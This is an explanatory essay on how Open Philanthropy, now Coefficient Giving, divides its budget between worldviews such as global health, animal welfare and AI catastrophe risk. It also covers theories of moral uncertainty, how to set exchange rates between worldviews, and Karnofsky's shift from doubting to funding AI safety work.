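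About 10% of all available capital would go to "straightforward charity", which helps less fortunate people by methods that do not depend on exotic or speculative claims. In practice this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. One reason was that people who saw the organisation spending only on causes like AI might doubt its motives. Some of its leaders also feared they might deceive themselves if all their causes were ambitious and unusual. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little, and more than half seemed too much if other grants could do far more good. The organisation chose 10% within that range without using a formula.

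Half of the 10% guaranteed that at least 5% of each year's giving would go to straightforward charity, because a gift made years ago does little to show present commitment. GiveWell could spend the other half whenever it would do the most good. The 10% was a minimum for this kind of giving, and near-termist buckets could add to it. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that by November 2026 the organisation had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028.

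The largest share, at least 50% of available capital, would probably go to long-termist work, including work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy expected this despite doubts in its leadership about giving so much moral weight to people who might never exist. Long-termism had the most value at stake. It also seemed likely to do well under fairness agreements, because other philanthropists neglected catastrophic risks and because the possible arrival of transformative AI would make this an unusually good time to influence the future. Animal welfare would also get a significant amount, but the plan gave no percentage. The two stated shares left at most 40% for everything else.

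These figures were tentative, and the organisation planned to change budgets gradually. Interested staff would each write down how they would divide the budget, compare their reasons and summarise the main disagreements. Moskovitz and Tuna would then make the final decision through Good Ventures, their foundation. In 2021, Cotra thought that staff members' preferred shares for long-termism might differ by no more than a factor of two, though she was not sure.

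The plan changed the standard that an AI safety grant had to meet. Open Philanthropy had previously tried to hold all its grants to a single benchmark, but it would now compare each grant with the last dollar spent in the same bucket. In the invented example, the research would have to do more for the far future than the weakest long-termist grant the funder would otherwise make. The funder would compare the research with malaria nets only once, when it set the size of each bucket.

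### The four worldviews now in use

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by 2021 the organisation was moving from the three-part scheme towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each bucket in its own units and also consider how quickly they would learn from results, how strange the work seemed and how easily they might be deceiving themselves. She contrasted improving vaccine manufacturing, which has better feedback and established experts to consult, with paying people with no track record to study machine learning so that they could try AI safety research. She said staff were more comfortable funding work with the weaknesses of the AI example when it looked better than the alternatives within its own worldview.

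*EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* praised worldview diversification but argued that the three worldviews did not justify the organisation's actual giving. Its substantial support for ordinary global health charities was hard to explain under those worldviews when both long-termist and animal welfare causes could arguably do far more good.

Coefficient Giving now names four worldviews, which were still in force in November 2026. They correspond only roughly to the earlier scheme.

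| Worldview now | Main concern | Closest equivalent in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | Measurable gains in wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people | Near-termist, human-centric |
| Global Catastrophic Risk | Unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential | Long-termist |
| Scientific and Technological Progress | Improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other | Set-aside for scientific research |
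| Animal-Inclusive | The welfare of non-human animals as well as humans | Near-termist, animal-inclusive |

In 2018, science had a reserved share of the budget for practical reasons, and it is now a worldview of its own. In 2021, Cotra said she could imagine giving economic growth a similar place. The organisation has since started a $120 million fund to speed up both growth and scientific progress (Coefficient Giving, 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*). Policy work and straightforward charity do not appear as separate worldviews.

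The description of catastrophic risk is also broader than the old definition of long-termism. A person can want to prevent an AI catastrophe because it would kill hundreds of millions of people now alive, without having a view on how much future generations matter. In the invented example, that person would value the research at 400 lives instead of 400 million, and their disagreement with supporters of malaria nets would be much more ordinary.

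The order of the reasons for diversifying has also changed. In 2016, Karnofsky presented expected value and diminishing returns first, then added that differences in values might make comparing worldviews meaningless. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason, and says diminishing returns are a weaker reason if one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. It also serves more donors than in 2016. Its former programme areas became funds open to other donors in November 2025, so someone convinced that AI is the most important problem can support that work alone. Other donors ask for its advice on how to divide their money.

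Perhaps the most important change for AI safety is how Coefficient Giving sets each worldview's share of the budget. The 2018 plan gave extra money to worldviews with more value at stake. Coefficient Giving says it now generally divides resources by how credible or well supported it finds each worldview, though it has no precise formula and might choose differently if one worldview came to dominate. It accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard. Under this rule, a larger estimate of the number of future people cannot increase the budget for preventing AI catastrophe unless it also makes the case for that work more credible. Cluster thinking limits arguments about a single grant in much the same way.

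## Comparing value across worldviews, and the charge of incoherence

A funder that wants to rank every grant on one list needs an exchange rate, which is how much of one worldview's good equals a unit of another's. Suppose the funder thinks a human is equally likely to count as much as 100 chickens or as much as 1,000,000. If it averages the two possibilities to get a single rate, the result depends on whether it measures value in humans or in chickens.

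If the unit is a human, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or 0.000001 of a human. The average is about 0.005, which makes a human worth about 200 chickens. If the unit is a chicken, a human is worth either 100 or 1,000,000 chickens, and the average is about 500,000. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the results differ by a factor of 2,500 because the larger number dominates each average. In human units, the larger number comes from the possibility that chickens matter a lot, and in chicken units it comes from the possibility that humans matter vastly more.

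The choice of unit can reverse a decision. On Karnofsky's 2016 figures, cage-free campaigns and malaria nets do equal good per dollar if a year of human life is worth about 10,000 hen years. If it is worth 200 hen years, the campaigns do 50 times as much good per dollar as the nets, and if it is worth 500,000, the nets do 50 times as much as the campaigns.

The invented AI grant has the same problem. At a credence of 5%, the research is worth 400 lives if only people now alive count, and 400 million if future generations do. Suppose the funder gives the two views even odds. Measured in present lives, the research averages about 200 million, against 1,000 for the nets. But measured in research grants, the nets are worth 2.5 on one view and almost nothing on the other, so they average about 1.25, which is more than the research's value of 1.

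Averaging the logarithms of the two chicken rates gives 10,000 in either unit, which happens to be an exact tie between the hens and the nets. But zero has no finite logarithm, so if the funder gives even a 1% chance to the view that chickens do not matter at all, that view alone decides the result. Open Philanthropy's human-centric worldview gives animals no weight, so averaging logarithms could not have helped.

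Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan described a similar reversal. If a funder measures value in human lives and gives the animal-inclusive worldview more than a 10% chance of being right, a chicken counts for more than 0.1% of a human, which would probably send a lot of money to animal welfare. If the funder measures in chicken lives, a 10% chance that a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens has almost the same effect as certainty. Karnofsky, who wrote the plan, found human units more intuitive because more seems to be at stake in the world if animals count. But he knew of no clear principle for preferring them, and he took this as a reason to use buckets. Staff who spend a bucket by one worldview's standards compare chickens with chickens, so they don't need a rate for converting between chickens and humans.

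### Buckets imply exchange rates anyway

A funder's grants imply an exchange rate between causes even if the funder never states one. Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, made this objection in 2023 in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. He considered a funder that gives each cause a fixed sum every year. If it pays for 10 units of one cause's good when the same money would have bought 2 units of another's, it acts as if the 10 are worth more than the 2. If it also chooses 3 units of the second good over 5 of the first, then a unit of the first is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the second. The next year, the budgets are the same but the grants are different, and the same reasoning may give a range that does not overlap with the old one.

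Suppose a funder has a health bucket and an AI safety bucket. The table shows what the last million dollars achieves in each, and moving a million dollars from one bucket to the other doesn't change these rates. A "unit" is some fixed reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

| | Last $1 million for health | Last $1 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 lives | 30 units |
| Year 2 | 300 lives | 10 units |

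When the funder leaves the money in health in the first year, it values 100 lives at 30 units or more, so it values a unit at 3.3 lives at most. When it leaves the money in AI safety in the second year, it values a unit at 30 lives or more, and no single exchange rate is consistent with both choices.

Now suppose the health staff give AI safety $1 million in the first year and get $1 million back in the second. Health loses 100 lives and gains 300, while AI safety gains 30 units and loses 10. Each bucket spends the same total as before, but the swap saves 200 more lives and reduces risk by 20 more units. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The funder can find this swap without knowing the true exchange rate, because using any rate between 3.3 and 30 lives per unit would lead to it.

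Sempere acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's real scheme was probably more sophisticated than this one. The 2018 plan divided capital, not just annual budgets, and staff could save money for a better year. Health staff could therefore have gained the extra 200 lives by waiting, and AI staff could have drawn on their capital early. But Sempere's objection applies more when budgets are steadier, and Open Philanthropy kept yearly budgets fairly stable because specialists needed to plan and much of the knowledge about a grant was in their heads.

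To arrange the swap, staff must also predict in the first year what will happen in the second. Sempere thought that estimation was fairly advanced in global health, just beginning in animal welfare, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the far future. Sempere estimated that improving it would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. Sempere wanted the foundation to assign relative values to each cause's results and equalise the value of the last dollar across causes and years. That would remove the inconsistency, but a funder cannot choose a rate on consistency alone. The swap is worthwhile at a rate of either 4 or 29 lives per unit, though the two rates would justify very different budgets for AI safety.

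### A thousandfold gap between hens and people

Ariel Simnegar argued in 2023 that the way Open Philanthropy split its funding between people and animals implied an exchange rate that hardly anyone would defend. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities, a research group, $315,500 to study the moral weight of different species. Simnegar combined the results with cost figures and concluded that cage-free campaigns were on average about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if further campaigns were only a tenth as cost-effective as the average, they would still be 100 times as cost-effective as those charities. Animal welfare had received an average of 17% of near-termist funding each year, and Simnegar wanted that share to grow towards a majority over several years.

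A funder cannot easily avoid this conclusion by rejecting one assumption. Someone who thinks pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters in a human life can shrink the gap by a factor of about 100. To close it, they must also value a unit of human welfare ten times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Simnegar also rejected the objection that a controversial cause should never get a majority of funding, pointing out that AI risk had received most of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

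The head of Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking replied that its own estimate of the gap was at most a factor of ten, not a thousand, and that a factor of ten was well within the margin of error. Staff tried to equalise returns within each area. They had not tested whether their figures were consistent enough to compare work on people with work on animals, and were unsure whether they should equalise returns between the two. If they became confident that they should, and large differences remained, they would probably move money, but only after giving programme staff plenty of notice.

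How much good a wrong split loses depends on how quickly returns diminish. On the curve used earlier, where ten times the money does twice the good, a 17% share for animals is ideal if the last dollar does equal good in both areas. If the last dollar does ten times as much good for animals, the 17% share loses about 22% of the good the money could do, and the ideal share is about 85%. If it does a thousand times as much, the loss is about 41%. A tenfold gap, the top of Open Philanthropy's own range, would therefore justify giving animals most of the money. Open Philanthropy's case for the existing split depended on the gap being much smaller, or on not comparing the areas.

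Carl Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had erred by measuring animals against a fixed human value, because the result depends on the choice of unit. In his example, there is a 1% chance that moral weight grows with the amount of computation in a brain, and an elephant's brain does a million times as much as a fruit fly's. If the fly is the unit, that 1% chance alone makes the elephant worth 10,000 flies. If the elephant is the unit, the same possibility means only that the fly might be worth almost nothing, which hardly changes its expected value. Shulman warned that fixing the larger mind's value leads, step by step, to the absurd conclusion that thermostats could outweigh insects.

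Rethink Priorities answered that it had considered this problem and still thought its approach worth developing. It added that other hypotheses suggest the opposite, because more intelligent animals may have less need for intense pain to avoid danger.

Shulman nevertheless favoured more money for animals, because so few other funders support the most effective work. A year later, in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (AW is animal welfare and GH is global health), Simnegar noted that most of the critical commenters agreed on that point. One of them preferred to weigh species by neuron count and still found animal charities ahead by a factor of ten, so people can agree about where the next dollar should go even when they disagree greatly about the exchange rate.

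### Redrawing the worldviews

The philosopher Richard Chappell argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had drawn the lines between worldviews in the wrong places. He saw little doubt that animals and future generations matter, and no good philosophical basis for a worldview concerned only with humans in the near term. Near-termism by itself might imply that a funder should help vast numbers of shrimp before poor people, which is not the commonsense priority. The case for pain relief for fetuses seems to belong with animal welfare, even though fetuses are human.

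Chappell proposed three replacement buckets. The first would fund the pure reduction of suffering in any species. The second would fund reliable growth in what humanity can do, including most global health work, because healthy people go on to help others. The third would fund long shots with very high potential impact, such as work against AI catastrophe. A funder would choose among them mainly by asking how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and how the total benefits of improving human lives compare with those of reducing suffering.

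Chappell expected this to be radical in theory but conservative in practice. Rohin Shah, a commenter, doubted that it would be conservative. He argued that funders with a bucket for growing humanity's capacity should choose people by their future ability to contribute, which might exclude the very poor, and should consider paying for more births as well as for fewer infant deaths. Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that the work would still go there, and that he knew of no proven, cheap way to raise birth rates. Another commenter said that most people fund global health because they value saving lives for its own sake, and see the wider benefits as a bonus. This seems a fair description of donors' motives, though Chappell doubted that anyone could turn it into a coherent view.

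Chappell thought the questions that separate his buckets were largely factual. If so, the original reason for having buckets is weaker. The lack of an exchange rate is a good reason to keep worldviews apart when they differ about whose lives count, but a much weaker one when they differ about how often speculative projects succeed, since more evidence could in principle settle that.

### Letting the buckets trade

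The simplest fix is to keep the buckets but allow loans or swaps between them. In the two-year example, health staff who give up $1 million in the first year save 100 fewer lives, and need about $330,000 in the second year to make up for it. AI staff gain 30 units from the money and could repay up to $3 million without being worse off. Any repayment between those figures benefits both sides, so the terms depend on who negotiates better. A foundation could then save fewer lives because its AI team bargained harder, which would be odd. Sempere calls exchange rates set this way "dangling" because they reflect bargaining position, skill and stubbornness instead of anything the funder values.

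Philosophers have worked on the closely related problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying how strongly each theory favours an action by one's credence in that theory, then adding up the results. This method requires an exchange rate between the theories, and theories that attach very high stakes to most choices can dominate the total, as *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) points out. It also rarely recommends splitting a donation. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming pills are five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If returns do not diminish, every dollar should go to deworming.

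### Parliaments and common scales

A moral parliament replaces the calculation with an imagined negotiation and vote among delegates of different moral theories. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes it as a way to steer AI systems, with each theory getting delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the underlying principle Proportional Say, which means that a theory's influence should depend on the credence it deserves and not on the size of the numbers it uses.

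Without negotiation, a simple majority vote would let a worldview with 51% of the delegates decide everything. More elaborate voting systems face a problem identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a system that avoids a dictator must usually either allow the vote to choose an option that every theory ranks below some other available option, or allow the choice between two options to depend on whether a third is available. Votes also discard information about how much each theory favours one option over another.

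A different approach puts the theories on a common scale, for example by giving each one the same distance between its best and worst options. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grantmaker who has four applications and is unsure whether animals count. Each project has one score for how good it is if animals count and another for how good it is if they do not.

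| Application | Animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody should fund the rat experiments, and their presence should not affect the choice among the other options. Without them, both columns have a range of 10, and with equal credences disease eradication wins with a total of 24, against 20 for each of the others. Adding the rat application raises the first column's range to 70, so its scores count for only a seventh as much, and cash wins by 11.4 to 11.1. The grantmaker can prevent this by ignoring options that are no better than another on either theory and worse on at least one. But a strong new application for animal welfare would still change the scale, so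 the exchange rate between causes would depend on who applied that year.

### Bargaining without an exchange rate

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied another method, in which imaginary representatives of the theories strike a bargain. They used John Nash's bargaining solution. For each theory, it takes the value of an option minus the value of what happens if the bargaining fails, and raises the difference to the power of the credence in that theory. It then multiplies these numbers together and selects the option with the highest product.

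Suppose a funder has credence p in a worldview that favours AI safety and 1 − p in one that favours health. Suppose also that a share x of the budget goes to AI safety, returns do not diminish, and each side gets nothing if the bargaining fails. The product to maximise is then xᵖ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵖ. Its logarithm, p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), is highest where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which gives x = p, so the funder should split the budget in proportion to credence. If a new argument makes the future look a million times more valuable, the product grows by the same factor, 1,000,000ᵖ, at every x, so the best split does not change.

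The bargain needs a disagreement point, the outcome if no deal is reached, but theories don't have one as real negotiators do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available result for each theory, and doing nothing, and found no compelling reason to prefer any of them. The choice matters because a representative with more to lose from failure has a weaker position. With some disagreement points, the bargain can produce the outcome favored by a theory with a credence of 1%.

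Nash's method also treats a guaranteed 60–40 split as equal in value to a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to one cause and a 40% chance of giving everything to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubted that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery.

Their most serious objection is that the answer depends on which decisions the person considers together. Jenny gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours the extinction work. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless but strongly condemns the killing. If Jenny treats the choices as separate bargains, she should toss a coin for each.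 If she treats them as one bargain, she should follow each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger, so she lets the two die and funds the extinction work.

Sempere's swap has the same structure. A funder can find the deal only by considering the two years together. Foundations can't plan all their future grants at once, so they will always miss some deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they left the question open.

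### Giving each theory property

The approach closest to Open Philanthropy's buckets gives each theory its own money. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines that each theory's representative owns a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares or trade with each other. If they have nothing to trade, the person splits the money by credence. Lloyd credits Karnofsky's posts with sketching some of these ideas earlier.

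Trades can involve more than money. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person is torn between a theory that favors more climate research and one that favors more donations to global health. The theories' representatives trade working hours for money, so the person spends more time on climate research and gives all the earnings to global health. A foundation could make a similar trade if its AI team was short of staff and its health team was short of money.

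Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop the idea as a "moral marketplace" in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They fill the gap that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left. Their disagreement point is the outcome in which each representative spends its own share. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Malaria nets are somewhat good on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

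In their figures, spending everything on a theory's favourite charity scores 10 under that theory, spending everything on its rival's favourite scores −10, and spending everything on nets scores 3. An even split between the two favourites scores 0 under both theories, which is worse than nets. A foundation would face a similar conflict if its science staff paid for work that sped up AI development while its AI safety staff paid to slow it down.

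Property rights work less well when the thing in dispute is indivisible. A foundation can split $100 million between AI safety and health, but it cannot half-support a law. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in their theory. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This gives a sensible answer in the trolley case, but it leaves a worldview with 49% credence no influence over an indivisible choice unless its representative can strike a deal.

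They answer the objection about Jenny by saying that a person should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider two choices together, so she should. This is reasonable advice for a funder too, though it leaves open how far ahead staff can usefully plan. Each representative's starting money also depends on the credences, so the funder still has to make the hardest judgment when deciding how large each bucket should be.

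### When the disagreement is about facts

All these methods address disagreement about what matters, but much of the disagreement about AI is about what will happen. Suppose two advisers care only about how many people now alive a grant saves, but one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the other at 25%. A funder who trusts them equally can average the two and get 15%. At that probability, the research saves 1,200 lives in expectation, compared with 1,000 for the nets. If half the money buys half the result, splitting it equally between the two grants saves 1,100. That is 100 fewer than funding the research alone, and the split doesn't serve competing values, because the advisers share the same ones.

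Counting in research grants would reverse this comparison too, since the nets are worth 2.5 grants if the first adviser is right and 0.5 if the second is, for an average of 1.5. That calculation is mistaken, because the value of a grant depends on which adviser is right. A life is worth the same in either case, so the funder should count in lives. With humans and chickens, by contrast, nobody can show which has the fixed value.

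Lloyd accepts that proportional splitting is usually a mistake when only facts are uncertain. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four fifths into stocks. Lloyd considers this irrational, but after reflection he still finds it intuitive to split between moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues add two reasons for splitting in the moral case, neither of which applies to two forecasts of the same event. Moral theories may have no common scale, and a compromise between them seems more attractive than a gamble on one.

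Karnofsky made a similar distinction in a footnote to the 2018 plan. He thought the ordinary expected-value approach was the right way to handle uncertainty about whether animals are conscious, which he treated as a question of fact. By the same reasoning, a funder should form a single estimate of how likely AI catastrophe is, however rough, and use it in every bucket, rather than create one bucket for people who think catastrophe is likely and another for people who think it is unlikely.

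Shared estimates would change what the buckets fund. Someone who cares only about people now alive should prefer the research to the nets once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 12.5%. A near-termist bucket should therefore start to fund AI safety if the evidence becomes strong enough, even if its values and size stay the same. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2018, when he wrote that benefits to the present generation alone might justify some work against global catastrophes. This shift is impossible for a bucket that staff may spend only on global health, or for a donation to a fund with a fixed cause.

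But some people doubt AI risk because they distrust all long speculative arguments. Averaging probabilities does not suit them, because it requires them to state a number they do not believe in. Splitting the budget makes more sense for this disagreement about method than for a simple disagreement over whether the probability is 5% or 25%.

### How much consistency is worth

Commenters who defended worldview diversification against Sempere questioned whether a funder has a single set of values to discover. One said that a person may have several parts or hold several worldviews at once, and that dividing the money was a good approximation of what such a person would do on reflection. Another said that Sempere had assumed away most of the problem by supposing that a unique coherent system existed. Sempere replied that people can estimate by introspection how much they value things, just as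 they estimate probabilities.

The commenters have a good answer to the demand for a single exchange rate. If someone who reflects on the question keeps arriving at 200 chickens on one day and 500,000 on another, writing down a number between them would only hide the conflict. But someone who holds both worldviews still has a reason to make the trade in the two-year example, because the result is better by the standards of both, even if they never settle how the two compare.

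Alexander Berger gave a more practical defence when Michael Plant, who later co-wrote the moral marketplace paper, criticised Open Philanthropy's philosophical assumptions. Berger wrote that the organisation was "less worried about internal consistency" than it thought philosophers should be. It was reluctant to put a lot of effort into becoming more consistent without large practical benefits, and it responded to a criticism by asking how its spending would change if the criticism were right. He also said that each additional worldview creates practical difficulties and makes it harder to choose the best grants.

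Open Philanthropy's analysis of its health and income grants tended to find that picking the wrong moral weight lost only 2% to 5% of the good the grants could do. Plant objected that this result depended on which moral views the analysis allowed, and that a wider range could make a much larger difference. The hen example shows why the range matters. Berger's standard is sensible for a threefold disagreement about the value of a life in different countries, but avoiding a possible loss of 22% or 41% of the good is the kind of practical benefit he said would justify the effort.

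Cotra explained to 80,000 Hours in 2021 why Open Philanthropy had separate teams. She was not sure that diversification had a rigorous philosophical justification. But she saw Open Philanthropy as a bet on thoughtful, broadly utilitarian philanthropy, which she said had never been tried, and she did not want the whole bet to depend on one very specific idea of what that meant. The long-termist team tried to succeed by being the best possible philosophers, and the near-termist team by being the best possible economists. She compared the philosophical argument to a train heading for "crazy town". The long-termists stay on the train, while the near-termists get off before it reaches the conclusion that only existential risk matters.

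She added that the near-termists relied far more on numbers. They could compare hundreds of options, such as reducing air pollution in India, by calculating how many lives each dollar improved. Long-termists often funded causes that about ten people in the world were working on, and spent most of their effort persuading potential grantees that the work was reasonable. Teams this different would have trouble agreeing on a common score for their grants, and forcing one on them might make both worse at their jobs. They could still lend each other money in years when one had much better opportunities than the other.

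## Does the method favour the status quo?

Cluster thinking may favour whatever people are already doing when a funder decides whether to take up a cause, although separate teams can keep an unusual cause going once it has been taken up. Cluster thinkers set a higher bar for strange conclusions, a practice called regression to normality. In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky suggests treating "what seems normal is good" as one of the perspectives to weigh. Paying to prevent an unprecedented AI catastrophe is not normal, so this perspective counts against the grant before anyone looks at the evidence.

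In the invented vote, malaria nets beat AI safety research 6 to 3, but a change in expert opinion would have given the research a 5 to 4 win. Suppose the funder adds a perspective that favours whatever is normal, with a weight of 2. The research then loses 6 to 5 even if the experts change their minds.

It is reasonable to give strange claims a low starting probability. Suppose one warning in a hundred turns out to be right, and someone finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if this warning is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, and more evidence could raise it further. Evidence about the danger does not change a vote for normality, because that vote depends on how strange the proposed action is, and an action usually seems strange when few people are doing it. A cluster thinker can therefore penalise the same strangeness twice, first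 in the starting probability and again in the vote. Karnofsky concedes that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs.

### Anchors, comparison cases and budgets

The anchor is whatever a person treats as normal, and people can choose very different ones. The transcript of a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) contains two examples. Karnofsky drew a graph of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and then shot up. Growth is normal over the past two centuries, but over the whole of history he called it an "unusual, miraculous situation" that a large enough disaster might end for good. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a future that either continues as "business as usual" or passes through a point where "something weird happens".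 He said that people who worry most about extinction expect both the worst and the best futures to pass through that point. Someone who starts from business as usual needs a lot of persuading that AI could change everything. Someone who starts from Karnofsky's graph needs less, because they have less reason to expect the present pattern to last.

The anchor also depends on the people someone spends time with, because ignoring a danger would seem strange among people who worry about it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

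A funder who counts precedents carefully can still introduce a separate bias by choosing only cases that point one way. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, that people have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. These cases suggest that people will restrain a dangerous technology, while the slow response to climate change suggests that they won't.

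Budgets add inertia, which favours the status quo even when everyone has judged the evidence correctly. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy planned to change budgets gradually. Suppose a funder decides that AI safety deserves 40% of its money instead of 10%, and closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year. AI safety gets 17.5% after one year and still only about 33% after five. This delay is harmful if the danger is close, but it limits the damage if the funder has made a mistake. Inertia can also make existing causes hard to cut, including ones that were once too strange to fund.

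### When to trust conventional opinion

Yudkowsky uses the term "modest epistemology" for the view that people should move towards average or expert opinion even when their own arguments seem stronger. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that expert opinion deserves this trust only where somebody gains by finding and correcting mistakes, as traders do when a share has the wrong price. Otherwise, even an obvious mistake can last for years. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its officials had little to lose if the policy was wrong, and outsiders could not profit by correcting it. The bank later changed course, and Yudkowsky took the economic improvement that followed as support for his view.

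But cranks also believe the experts have bad incentives. Such a story is easy to invent, and anyone who accepts it has an excuse to ignore the best evidence against their view.

Karnofsky's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears. In the GiveWell essay he compares ideas to markets, which are harder to beat the more intelligence and effort other people put into them. On this view, someone who knows a topic well has less reason to defer. But when a person knows little about an area, Karnofsky would assume that others have already searched it thoroughly, while Yudkowsky would ask whether anyone had a reason to search it. Applied to AI risk around 2010, these rules led to opposite conclusions.

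### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that artificial intelligence carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, a strong opportunity for donors.

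In 2012, Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to its arguments:

- The institute wanted to work out in theory how to give an extremely powerful AI safe goals before anyone switched it on. Karnofsky thought the result would still be disastrous more than 90% of the time, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, because complex plans usually fail without trial and error.
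- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the user to decide.
- The institute's scenario combined many specific assumptions. Karnofsky gave a probability of over 90% that its distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

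He also doubted the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, seemed reluctant to test its abilities, and had lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that the institute's leading figures rejected it too.

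Only a small part of this critique relied on the limit on uncertain arguments. Most of it was about how AI would behave and whether the institute was competent. Karnofsky wrote that he would have found the scenario likely enough to deserve investment if the only objections had been more familiar ones, such as doubts about how soon such AI would arrive.

### What changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he identifies the missing endorsements as the most important reason for his earlier doubts. He had assumed that any important topic would have recognised experts. Since few experts supported the institute, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. His best guess was that these involved the difference between tools and agents.

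This was a guess about what experts thought, so he could check it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation and spoke to a few researchers. By June he suspected that people were neglecting the problem even though action might help.

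The biggest change came after Nick Bostrom published a book that year about the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field. After a conference on AI safety in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. No established field had expertise in the whole problem.

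Karnofsky had other reasons too. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, were advancing quickly. These methods made it seem easier to build agents than he had thought, and harder to see how a system reached its decisions. He had also studied the history of philanthropy, including 100 claimed successes, and found more people than he expected who had achieved a lot mainly through reasoning. Jeremy Bentham, for example, used simple arguments to support equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery when both were unpopular. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he used to expect simple, uncomfortable arguments to collapse on investigation, but now takes them seriously until somebody finds a flaw.

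Some of the delay reflects cluster thinking working as intended. Karnofsky demanded more robust support, looked for it and changed his mind when he found it. But when he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought its message was very similar to what the institute had been arguing for years, though clearer and more careful. Since the argument had changed much less than its reception, it is hard to attribute the whole delay to a sensible demand for evidence.

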